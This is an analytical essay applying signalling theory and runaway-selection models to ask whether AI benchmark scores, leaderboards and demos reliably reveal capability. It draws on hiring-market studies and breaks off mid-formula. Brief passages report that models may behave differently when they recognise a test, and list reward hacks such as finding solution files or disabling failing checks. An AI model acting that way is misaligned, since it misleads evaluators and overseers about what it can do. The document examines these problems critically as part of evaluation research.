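# Whether displayed AI capabilities carry reliable information about underlying quality

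## What a display is, and when it tells us something

People who buy, fund, rate or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems can seldom observe how well a system will do a particular job. They infer it from test scores, published rankings, demonstrations and announcements of solved problems. Biologists and economists have studied this kind of inference for decades as signalling theory. A peahen cannot inspect a peacock's genes and an employer cannot inspect an applicant's diligence, so each relies on something visible. When biologists call a signal honest, they mean that it is right often enough that an animal does better by responding to it than by ignoring it, whether or not the signaller intends to communicate anything.

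For AI systems, a *display* is anything observable that someone may use to judge a system, such as a score, a rank, a demo or a solved problem. *Quality* is the hidden property that this person cares about, here what the system can do reliably in their intended use. An *evaluator* is whoever makes choices based on displays, whether a buyer, a human rater, an investor, a regulator or another AI model. The central question is whether displays depend on quality or only on evaluators' tastes. A system might climb a ranking because it has become more able, or because its developer has learned what the raters reward, in which case its rank is no evidence of quality.

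### Benchmarks, leaderboards and judge models

The most familiar display is a score on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) adds a condition from earlier work, that a research community must have adopted the tasks and scoring rule as a shared way of comparing methods. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 software-engineering tasks, and a system's score is the share it passes. The system tested is usually a model plus a *harness*, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retries, so the score measures the two together.

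A leaderboard ranks systems by results like these. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, distinguish two forms. Static leaderboards rank models by their scores on a fixed set of questions. Arenas, of which Chatbot Arena is the best known, rank them by votes. A visitor types a request, reads the answers of two models and picks the better one. An operator can turn these votes into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B equals A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win three votes in four. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The French government's arena uses this method. According to *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on that arena, its ranking reflects users' relative preferences and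 not performance on specific tasks, and both the choice of prompts and the kind of person who votes influence the order.

A *judge model* is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Testers use one when no program can check an answer, and they usually give it a rubric, a written list of the criteria for each grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to check a judge model's grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automated grading can lead testers to measure what a machine scores easily instead of what they wanted to measure. A judge model is an evaluator, but its verdicts are themselves displays to anyone who reads the ranking.

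### Who displays, and who chooses

Developers do most of the displaying. They run tests, decide which results to publish and stage the demos. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, takes a broader view in which any observable output can be a signal, and firms, individual developers and AI systems can all be senders. Including AI systems is reasonable, since the International Network cautions that a model may behave differently when cues in its input suggest a test, and may recognise a test without mentioning it. A tester would then see different behaviour from what a user would get. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Rosenstock warns against assuming one, because a signal can differ from what its sender meant, and some senders intend nothing.

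Buyers, funders, regulators and the press are on the choosing side. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, map what each of them can observe. Buyers use scores as a proxy for abilities they cannot assess themselves, which makes an AI system what economists call a credence good. Regulators observe neither a system's abilities nor its users' satisfaction, so they act on public scores, audits, incident reports and news coverage. Funders look at scores, market adoption and press sentiment, and because their money flows to high scorers, it makes a high score even more valuable. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also lists procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of test reports.

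These people want to know different things. Hardy and her co-authors interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States in September 2024. The researchers among them wanted to know whether a new method beat an old one, and a better score was enough to show that; one said that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark does not get published. People who built products asked whether a system was good enough for their own users. A policy researcher wanted to know the absolute level of a capability, since a society cannot prepare for a risk if it knows only that one model is riskier than another. The same score can therefore be good evidence for one evaluator and nearly useless to another. An interviewee who worked on medical AI had found that results on multiple-choice questions carried over poorly to the clinic.

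How much a display tells us also depends on how directly the quality in question can be measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra, from a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. A tester can measure a criterion directly, but has to measure a construct through proxies and argue that they represent it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which they do. Even a score on a criterion can hide differences that would matter to someone who needs dependable answers. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on a task of spotting invalid logic. The models answered each table question fairly consistently across attempts, but on the logic questions the same model was more likely to be right once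 and wrong the next time.

### How far a pass should move an estimate

A display is *informative* if high-quality systems produce it more often than low-quality ones. Suppose 20 of the 100 systems on a market can do a certain job, and a buyer asks each for a demo. Systems that can do the job pass 90% of the time, and the others pass 30% of the time. The buyer should then expect 42 passes, 18 from systems that can do the job and 24 from systems that can't. A pass therefore raises the estimated chance that a system can do the job from 20% to 43%.

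How much a display should change our estimate depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the display from an able system divided by its probability from an unable one. In the example it is 90/30, or 3. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the odds after seeing the display equal the odds before multiplied by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, which is the same 43%. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, however impressive the demo.

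Now suppose developers coach the unable systems for this demo until they pass it 80% of the time, without making them any better at the job. The ratio falls to 1.125. Now 64 unable systems pass alongside the 18 able ones, so a pass raises the estimate only to 22%. The demo and the able systems haven't changed, but a pass has lost nearly all its value as evidence because the unable systems can now pass too.

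Hidden retries have a similar effect, even without coaching. If each attempt is independent, an unable system with a 30% chance of passing will pass at least once in three attempts 66% of the time, and an able one almost always will. If the developer shows only the successful attempt, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and a pass now raises the estimate to 28%. A buyer who does not know how many attempts the developer made cannot tell which calculation applies.

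A failure is still informative after the coaching, though a pass barely changes the buyer's estimate. The systems that still fail are 2 able ones and 16 unable ones, so a system that fails has an 11% chance of being able, down from 20%. This may explain part of a pattern that Hardy and colleagues found in their interviews, where a low score could keep a model from being used but a high score did not get it accepted. The practitioners themselves gave a more direct reason, that the tests did not resemble the use.

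The same arithmetic helps explain a paradox reported by Sadeghi and colleagues, who interviewed eight computer scientists recruited largely through one university. All eight distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as "weak priors" to narrow the search. Strictly speaking, a ranking is weak evidence rather than a weak prior, but the practice is reasonable. A display with a likelihood ratio only a little above 1 is still worth checking if doing so takes no effort and a test on one's own task follows. Most of the eight ran such tests.

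### Noise, overstatement and understatement

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the score *s* of a system as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the hidden quality, *ξ* is a systematic bias, *ε* is random error and *B* is the validity of the benchmark, by which they mean how well its tasks tell the strongest current systems apart. When nearly every system solves nearly every task, or when the tasks have leaked out, *B* falls and the random error grows. A display can thus mislead in three ways. It can be noisy, it can overstate quality (a positive *ξ*), or it can understate it (a negative *ξ*).

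Noise is the easiest of these to quantify. With 500 independent tasks and a true success rate near 79%, the standard error of the score, roughly how far it typically falls from the true rate, is 1.8 percentage points. Two systems a point apart may well be equally good. NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on these particular questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of questions like them. Some pairs of models differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and evaluators nearly always want to know the second.

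When systems are ranked by score, random error tends to inflate the top score, because the leading system is probably both good and lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified, using a snapshot of 173 systems in which two share the lead at 79.2%. They drew random subsets of the tasks 5,000 times, ranked all the systems on each subset and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling to 500 tasks, they put the leaders' excess at 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated excess. The procedure could not cleanly separate the first 13 systems from one another. It treats the tasks as independent draws from one pool, which software tasks may not be,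 although the adjustments changed little when the team resampled in other ways.

Overstatement can also have causes other than luck, which adding more tasks will not remove. *Contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, lets a model recall an answer it could not have worked out. A model may also exploit a loophole in the test. The International Network lists searching for the answers online, switching off checks that would have failed, and finding solution files left in the test environment.

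Understatement gets less publicity, perhaps because no developer advertises it. A tester has to bring out what a model can do, which is called *elicitation*, and a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The model may refuse a task because of its safeguards, or the provider may be running it in a degraded form. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes more generally that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the computing power, which often differ from those used in practice, so the error can go either way. Overstatement hurts buyers, who pay for ability the model lacks, but a regulator who wants to know whether a system can help with a cyberattack has more to fear from a score that is too low.

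### Four reasons to trust or favour a display

Some displays are an *index*, meaning that they are physically or logically tied to quality, so nobody can produce them without it. A mathematical proof that a proof-checking program accepts comes close, because it cannot pass unless it is valid. But it establishes only that theorem, and the system might not be able to prove another.

Any sender can produce other displays, but low-quality senders find them harder or less rewarding to produce than high-quality senders do. This condition is called *differential cost*, and the economist Michael Spence based his model of education as a signal to employers on it. In the demo example, coaching removed this condition by making it easy for systems that could not do the job to pass.

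A claim that takes no money or effort to make can still be reliable if somebody punishes false ones. A vendor who writes an error rate into a contract, and pays damages when the system exceeds it, has a reason to promise only what the system can deliver. Without a penalty or some similar link to the system's actual performance, the claim is not evidence of quality. Rosenstock makes the same point about companies' ethical commitments, which in her view cannot signal ethical intent unless they are robustly consistent with what the companies then do.

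A display can also be *arbitrary*, meaning that it succeeds because evaluators like it, whatever the quality behind it. Biologists have shown in models that a preference and the trait it favours can drive each other upward, a process called runaway selection. All eight computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* preferred arenas to static leaderboards, one of them because the prompts come from real users. That is a good reason if voters can recognise a better answer, but a poor one if they are voting for a pleasant manner.

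An observer who sees only that developers supply a display and evaluators reward it cannot tell which of these explanations is right, but the explanations make different predictions. If scores follow quality, higher-scoring systems should also do better at work that no rater has looked at, and raters with other tastes should rank the systems in largely the same order. If taste alone sustains the scores, higher-scoring systems should do no better at such work, and the order should change when raters' tastes change. Mixtures are likely, since a vote in an arena can reflect both an answer's correctness and its tone. For a mixture, it matters how large the likelihood ratio is and whether it shrinks as developers learn what wins votes.

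## Theory: displays kept honest by what they cost the weak

Coaching made the demo unreliable evidence because it let systems that could not do the job pass easily. Economists worked out the general form of this problem for job applicants. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring and may not learn it until some time afterward, so hiring is a little like buying a lottery ticket. The employer can observe many other things about the applicant, and Spence used the word "signal" only for those the applicant can change at some cost, with education as his example.

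### Spence's model in numbers

Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to the employer, any other worker is worth 1, and the employer pays applicants what it believes they are worth. Education in this model teaches nothing useful, and each unit costs an able worker 0.5 and any other worker 1, counting time and strain as well as fees. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y* units is able, so it pays 2 to applicants who reach that level and 1 to the rest.

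No worker gains by stopping short of *y* or going beyond it, so each chooses either no education or exactly *y* units. A less able worker gets 1 without qualifying and 2 − *y* by qualifying, so stays out if *y* is more than 1. An able worker gets 1 without qualifying and 2 − 0.5*y* by qualifying, so qualifies if *y* is less than 2. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, an able worker nets 1.25 by qualifying, while a less able one would net only 0.5. The employer's belief turns out to be true, so nothing it learns after hiring gives it a reason to revise that belief. Spence calls this a signalling equilibrium.

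Any bar within that range sorts applicants equally well, but a bar at 1.9 costs the able more than a bar at 1.1. Workers may not benefit from the sorting. If half of all applicants are able and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Once education serves as a signal, the less able get 1, and the able keep less than 1.5 after paying for education, because the bar has to be above 1.

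Sorting depends on the gap between the two costs. If a unit costs the able *a* and the others *b*, then by the same reasoning the required level must lie between 1/*b* and 1/*a*. Suppose a new tool cuts the others' cost from 1 to 0.6, while the cost to the able stays at 0.5. The range shrinks to between 1.67 and 2, and the employer can still sort people by raising the required level. If the others' cost falls to 0.51, the range runs only from 1.96 to 2. At 0.5 there is no range left, and any level that attracts the able attracts everyone.

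Spence points out that a requirement can persist without conveying any information, even if meeting it costs every applicant the same. Suppose the employer assumes that applicants below the bar are certainly less able and that those above it are average. If half the applicants are able, those who qualify get 1.5 instead of 1, and even the less able gain by qualifying as long as the bar is below 0.5. Everyone therefore qualifies, and the employer never meets an applicant who would disprove its assumption about those below the bar. A benchmark that every serious developer has to report could end up like this. A missing score would count heavily against a model, but a good one would not distinguish it from its rivals.

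A gap in costs is also not enough on its own to separate able workers from the rest. If workers can buy only 1 or 3 units of education, 3 costs too much even for the able, and 1 costs too little to deter the others. Test designers face a similar problem when the available tests are either so easy that nearly all systems pass or so hard that none do. Spence also notes that a signal may work for some jobs and fail for others, because its cost can be low for people with one kind of ability and not for people with another.

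### Handicaps, and why waste is beside the point

Biologists came to the same question from the peacock's tail, which seems to make survival harder. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed what he called the handicap principle, that the tail's function is to be a burden. A male who survives despite it must be in good condition, and a signal that imposed no burden would be easy to fake. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how he later went further, claiming that signals are honest because they are wasteful, under a special kind of selection that favours waste over efficiency.

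Few biologists accepted this until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. Each male in the model chooses how much to advertise given his quality, and honest advertising is stable if advertising more harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. This is essentially Spence's condition with offspring in place of money. Grafen presented the model as a vindication of Zahavi, and most of the field agreed.

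Penn and Számadó argue that the field misread the model. Its males waste nothing, because each invests the amount that benefits him most. This fits a separate proposal that Zahavi made in 1977 and contradicts the handicap principle. Penn and Számadó add that later theory has shown that the cost honest signallers actually bear is neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. It is not sufficient because every worker can bear a cost without the employer learning anything, as with the requirement described above. It is not necessary because a penalty that falls only on liars can keep signals honest at no cost to honest senders.

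A display can also separate good sellers from bad ones if it costs them the same but benefits good sellers more. Suppose a display costs every seller 0.7. It earns a good seller 1, because customers stay, and a bad seller 0.5, because customers leave after trying the product. Only good sellers will buy the display. An evaluator therefore learns little from how much a sender spent without also knowing what the same display would have cost a worse sender and what it would have earned that sender.

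Grafen's own version of the condition requires that adding one eyespot to a tail of 100 reduce a fine peacock's survival less than a poor one's. The biologist Getty pointed out that this treats the loss in survival and the gain in mating success as if they could be added together, whereas a male's reproductive success depends on mating success multiplied by survival. Without that assumption, the condition requires only that the fine peacock gain more overall from another eyespot than the poor one does, which is so abstract that honest signalling might look like a lucky accident.

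Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, give a reason why honest signalling should be common. They treat a male's quality as the amount of resources he can divide between signalling and survival. The benefits of the two multiply, so neglecting either one lowers their product. A male with more resources will therefore usually do best to put more into both, and larger signals then indicate higher quality.

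In one of their examples, a male's mating success is 1.5*u* − 0.7*u*², where *u* is the amount he puts into signalling, and his survival equals whatever is left of his budget. If fitness is the product of the two, the best *u* is about 0.43 for a male with a budget of 1 and about 0.69 for a male with a budget of 2. If fitness were the sum, both would put about 0.36 into signalling, and the signal would reveal nothing about their budgets.

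The result may not hold if each further investment in survival brings sharply increasing returns, because the best-endowed males may then shift their resources to survival and signal less than poorer males do. If males can get some matings without signaling, the poorest may do best not to signal, and a missing signal then shows only that a male is somewhere in the lower range. Fromhage and Henshaw's account does not require waste, and they offer it as a replacement for the handicap metaphor.

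An index needs none of this, since a low-quality sender cannot produce it at all. The biologist John Maynard Smith first called such signals "revealing handicaps" and later classified them separately. Spence used "index" differently, to mean features that an applicant cannot change, such as age, which may be unrelated to quality.

### Free claims and checkable ones

Much of what vendors say about AI systems is what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard model of cheap talk, a message can carry some information if the interests of sender and receiver overlap enough.

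Suppose a system's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the vendor wants the buyer's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. If the buyer took exact numbers at face value, the vendor would add 0.1 to each, so the buyer can't believe them. The vendor can still credibly say "weak" or "strong" if the buyer takes "weak" to mean below 0.3 and "strong" to mean above it. The buyer then estimates 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". A vendor whose system is at exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two words. Vendors below 0.3 prefer "weak" and vendors above it prefer "strong". If the vendor wants the estimate to be 0.25 or more too high, no dividing line works and the words carry no information. The same is true if the vendor simply wants the highest possible estimate.

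Evidence from online labour markets is consistent with both halves of this result. *Cheap Talk Messages for Market Design*, by Horton, Johari and Kircher, models employers who can state for free how much they are willing to pay for ability, and shows that these statements can be informative under certain conditions. Employers have a reason to be truthful because exaggerating would attract applicants who ask for more money.

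Workers who describe their own availability have no such reason to be honest. *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes a large platform where workers could post for free how many hours they had to spare. When the feature was new, 45% claimed more than 30 hours a week, and those who signalled that they had time accepted more invitations. Years later, 88.6% claimed more than 30 hours, and they accepted 37.9% of invitations, almost exactly the same share as workers who had written only that they were open to offers. Even busy workers benefit from receiving invitations, so they claimed to be free too.

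A verifiable fact is different, because the sender can withhold it but cannot make it up. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers can then learn a good deal from silence. Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every developer has taken the test, and buyers know this. If buyers assume that an unpublished score is average, 50, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent developers then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this continues until buyers take silence to mean a score of 0. The process stops earlier if publishing is costly. For example, if it costs a developer as much as a 10-point drop in the buyer's estimate, developers below 20 stay silent and buyers should read silence as a score of about 10.

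The argument depends on buyers knowing who has taken the test. Suppose half the developers have not, and that their systems are as good on average as the rest. A developer with a poor score can now pass for one that has not taken the test. By the same reasoning as before, developers who scored below about 41 stay silent, and buyers should estimate any system without a score at about 41. It therefore matters whether developers announce in advance which tests they will run. If a company published a particular score for its last four models and omits it for the fifth, readers have good reason to think the result was poor. They have much less reason to think so if the company has never reported that test.

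Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning also shows only that a seller would disclose a true score, not that the score reflects the quality the buyer cares about. Even a verifiable score may be the best of many hidden attempts.

### When writing became cheap

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) offers a rare measurement of a costly signal before and after it became easy to produce. The signal is the short written proposal that freelancers submit, along with a price, when they apply for small jobs on Freelancer.com. The paper uses the site's internal records of about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew some 2.7 million applications. It divides the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 the site added its own tool that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile.

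A language model measured tailoring by comparing each proposal with its job post and answering nine questions with 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had evidently read the post and understood the task, and these counted double. The other four were about general qualities such as clear English. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker scored zero on the tailoring questions. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. On a small subset, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

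Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote more closely tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average time was 1.47 minutes, so the signal was informative although it took little time. This supports Penn and Számadó's point that the size of a signal's cost matters less than how the cost varies between senders.

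In data from after March 2024, the premium was $14.85. It had fallen by about 42%, rather than disappearing completely as Galdin and Silbert's abstract suggests. The premium reflects what employers still believed, which can be checked against how the jobs turned out. Among hired workers, tailoring no longer predicted five-star completion. This evidence is limited because it covers only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 in the earlier period, and excludes applicants whom employers didn't choose.

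The mechanism is clearer. Proposals from the site's tool averaged 11.88 on the scale, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among workers who used the tool, those who spent more time on an application tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer reflected workers' effort.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how losing such a signal affects hiring. They fitted a model in Spence's tradition to the earlier data and simulated the same market without written signals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Part of the reason is that reputation score, country and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have higher costs of doing the work, so they lost out when workers competed mainly on price.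 Employers gained slightly (less than 1%) because they paid less for weaker workers. The simulation removes the signal entirely, a larger change than the fall in the premium, and holds fixed everything else that language models may have changed.

A field experiment cannot cover a whole market, but it can isolate the effect of the writing tool. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran two at Tilburg University, using cover letters. Help from a language model improved the letters, most of all those of weaker applicants, which narrows the gap in signalling costs between more and less able applicants. The better letters did not bring more interview invitations, because the gains were in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. Recruiters in that experiment did not know who had used a model, according to *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs*, the follow-up's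 registration in the AEA RCT Registry. When recruiters in the follow-up learned which letters had been written with a model's help, they valued good human-written ones more. The team used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now an old model, as noted in *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a press text reposted by a Shanghai university. Newer models might have a larger effect.

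Writing help does not always make applications less informative. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an earlier field experiment in which writing assistance that did not generate text raised jobseekers' hires and wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, since AI help may affect experts' applications differently from those of less skilled people, making evaluators' judgements better or worse. Help can make an evaluation more accurate when it lets able people express what they know, much as good elicitation lets a capable model show its ability, but it is closer to coaching when it supplies what the applicant lacks.

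### Paying to be noticed

If free claims are worthless and easily produced writing has lost some of its value, a platform can charge for a signal. Filippas and colleagues tested this in 2021, before ChatGPT, on the same platform where nearly everyone claimed to be available. Any worker could rent an "Available Now" badge for about 30 cents a week, but only a random half of 84,425 employers could see the badges. Employers who saw them formed 2.63% more contracts. The workers who rented badges were busier than average but more willing to accept more work. Two years after the platform introduced the badge for everyone, renters were still getting about 50% more invitations.

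The price was 30 cents for everyone, which deters almost no one. According to the team, the badge stayed honest because an invitation is worth less to a worker who has no time for the job. In Penn and Számadó's view, such a difference in benefit is enough to keep a signal honest.

*Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes a second experiment, in which workers could bid for one of the top three places in an employer's list of applicants. Some of the 106,788 employers saw these applications at the top, labelled as paid placements. Others saw them at the top without a label, and a control group saw the list in its ordinary order. Even in the control group, applications that workers had tried to promote were twice as likely to lead to a hire, so the workers who tried to advertise were those employers tended to want anyway.

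Promotion itself raised the chance of being hired by 40.8%. About four fifths of this increase came from the position in the list and one fifth from the label, so most of the advantage came from being seen first rather than from any information in the payment. The team detected no difference between the groups in what employers spent or how they rated the work. But LaMontagne reports in *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?*, an MIT summary of both experiments, that employers who saw which workers had paid were more likely to rehire them. A high place in a ranking of AI systems may likewise win customers partly because people look at the top of a list first.

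### Which AI displays cost a weak developer more

The hiring studies cover job seekers, some of whom used AI. None tested AI systems or the companies that build them, so the studies can show that the mechanism operates in real markets but not how strongly it operates in the AI market. For AI displays, we have to examine directly whether a high result costs a weak developer more than a strong one.

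Whether the costs of a high public benchmark score fit Spence's assumption depends on how the developer achieves it. Building a more capable model fits, because it costs less for a strong team with good data. But shortcuts, such as deliberately contaminating the training data, probably cost a weak developer about as much as a strong one.

Suppose, using Spence's numbers, that a unit of score costs a strong developer 0.5 and a weak one 1 by honest work, and that a shortcut costs either of them 0.6. Only the weak developer takes the shortcut, and an evaluator can still separate the two by setting the bar between 1.67 and 2. If the shortcut costs 0.5 or less, both developers face the same cost and no bar separates them. The evaluator can raise the shortcut's cost, for example by keeping the questions secret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* similarly suggests that, for human candidates, tests that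 prohibit AI may restore the value of a signal. Nobody seems to have published estimates of what a given score costs a weak AI developer by either route, so it is unknown how close real benchmarks are to the point where they no longer separate strong developers from weak ones.

A large training budget looks more like a costly signal, but $100 million is the same expense for a weak developer as for a strong one. The budget can therefore distinguish them only if they expect different returns. A developer can hope to recover the money only if it expects customers to try the model and stay. The signal works if developers know how good their models will be and spend their own money. It works less well if investors provide the money because of earlier benchmark scores, since the budget then partly reflects those scores.

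Training also differs from education in Spence's theory because it improves the AI model. Spence observed that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everybody invests heavily and it may stop being a signal. In that case, a training budget helps predict a model's quality, as engine size helps predict a car's speed, but outsiders learn nothing more about the team from it. If outsiders can't check an announced budget, the announcement is cheap talk.

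Public commitments work differently again. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in *Decoding Intentions* by when and how the sender pays:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test and evaluate one's models.
- Sunk costs are those that the sender bears from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
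- Installment costs fall due later, such as continued verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time, such as investment in more interpretable models.

CSET examines commitments as signals of intentions, and they can reveal only a limited amount about ability. A company that intends to break a promise to submit its models to outside testing has more to lose by making it, so the promise may reveal whether the company is serious. It distinguishes able developers from weak ones only if the tests would expose the weak ones. CSET also warns that companies may assess costs differently from governments, so an observer may misjudge how much a promise binds the company.

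Some commitments cost a vendor more if its system is weaker. Suppose a vendor promises to pay $100 for every job its system gets wrong, on a contract for 1,000 jobs that would otherwise earn it $10,000 in profit. A system that fails 2% of the time costs the vendor $2,000 in damages, and one that fails 20% of the time costs $20,000, so only the vendor with the better system will sign. Because the damages depend on failures in actual use, the vendor can't reduce them by preparing for a test, as it can to raise a benchmark score. But the contract has to specify what counts as a failure, and the customer has to be able to detect one. The vendor must also have enough money to pay the damages, since a firm that expects to go bankrupt risks little by promising too much.

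## Theory: displays and the taste for them that grow together

The signalling models explain when evaluators can learn something from a display, but they assume that evaluators want quality. The theory of runaway selection explains where a taste for a display can come from, and shows that the display can spread even if it makes its bearers worse off.

### Fisher's argument

Charles Darwin attributed the peacock's tail to the preferences of peahens but did not explain how those preferences could evolve. According to Lande and Arnold (1985), the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher supplied an explanation for species in which males contribute only sperm to the next generation. Fisher outlined the idea in 1915 and developed it in a book in 1930.

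Suppose males with slightly longer tails happen to be slightly healthier. Females who prefer them will have healthier offspring, so both long tails and the preference become more common. Once enough females share the preference, a long tail also brings more matings. A female then gains by choosing a long-tailed male even if tail length is no longer related to health, because her sons will have long tails and attract many mates.

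When a female chooses a long-tailed male, their offspring tend to inherit genes for a long tail from him and genes for preferring one from her, so the two sets of genes occur together more often than by chance. As females' choices make long tails more common, the preference therefore spreads too, and a stronger preference favours still longer tails. Fisher expected the tail and the preference to grow faster and faster. He thought the growth would stop when long tails killed so many males that extra matings no longer made up for the loss.

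The display need not be linked to health at the start. Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, note that the process could begin by chance, for instance in a small group that splits off from a larger population, or from a liking for bright colours that females acquired for some unrelated reason.

A preference can spread without doing its owner any good. Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020), in *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, explain this by comparison with a "green beard" gene, an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Such a gene spreads because its carriers help other carriers. Similarly, a long-tailed male is more likely than average to have had a mother who preferred long tails, and so to carry the preference gene himself. When a female with that gene chooses him, she gives a mating advantage to a male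 who probably carries it too.

### Kirkpatrick's model in numbers

In 1982 Mark Kirkpatrick turned Fisher's argument into a model simple enough to work by hand. *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory* (Kuijper, Pen and Weissing, 2012) sets it out in full. One gene determines whether a male has the display, another determines whether a female prefers it, and each animal carries a single copy of each gene. Choosing does not reduce a female's survival or fertility, and every female mates.

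Suppose males with the display are 20% less likely to survive to adulthood than other males. A share *p* of females are choosy, and each of them is three times as likely to mate with a given male who has the display as with one who lacks it. The rest mate at random.

When *p* = 20% and the display is rare, a male who has it and survives gets the usual number of matings from the 80% of females who are indifferent and three times the usual number from the 20% who are choosy. His total is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 times the usual number. Since only 80% of males with the display survive, they leave on average 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 times as many offspring as plain males, and the display spreads. Their 12% advantage shrinks as the display spreads, because the choosy females divide their matings among more males.

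The display stops spreading when its frequency among males, *t*, reaches

*t* = *p*(1/*s* + 1/*k*) − 1/*k*

where *s* is the loss of survival, 0.2, and *k* = 3(1 − *s*) − 1 = 1.4. For *p* = 20%, this gives 43%. To check it, suppose that 700 sons hatch, 300 of them with the display, along with 700 daughters, of whom 140 are choosy. Leaving aside deaths that affect both kinds of male equally, 240 males with the display and 400 without it survive. The 560 indifferent females have 210 of their matings with males who have the display. For the choosy females the odds are 720 to 400, which gives 90 matings. The total is 300 out of 700, so the next generation has the display in the same proportion as this one.

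If fewer than 12.5% of females are choosy, the display dies out. If at least 30% are choosy, every male ends up with it, even though it kills a fifth of the males who would otherwise have survived and as many as 70% of females have no preference for it.

The display does not indicate vigour here, and a female who wanted sons that survive should avoid males that have it. Yet in the example with 700 males, survivors with the display average 1.25 matings and the others average 1, so a scientist who measured quality by number of matings would conclude that males with the display are better.

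Whether a display spreads can depend on how common the preference for it is at the start. Veller and colleagues simulated a version in which animals have two copies of each gene, again with a threefold preference and a 20% loss of survival. The display, which began at 5%, spread to every male when the preference gene began at 25% and disappeared when that gene began at 15%. In both cases the preference stopped changing soon afterwards, because males no longer differed. When the simulation allowed the display gene to mutate, some variation remained, and the preference could go on spreading or declining for thousands of generations.

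Ponkshe and Endler (2018), in *Effects of female preference intensity on the permissiveness of sexual trait polymorphisms*, also examined a version with two kinds of male that survive equally well and two kinds of female, each preferring a different kind of male. From some starting points every male ends up with one trait, from others every male ends up with the other, and from those in between both traits persist. Stronger preferences widen the range of starting points from which both persist.

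### What makes a display run away

The display in Kirkpatrick's model can't develop further once every male has it, so the model can't show the endless growth that Fisher described. Lande (1981) treated tail length and preference as quantities that many genes influence, and found that endless growth was possible. Natural selection in his model favours a tail of intermediate length, but preferences can overcome that selection.

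Let *z* be how far the average tail exceeds the length that is best for survival, and *y* the average strength of females' preference for long tails. In the version that Kuijper and colleagues give, the net pressure on tail length is

*F* = *a* × *y* − *z*/*w*

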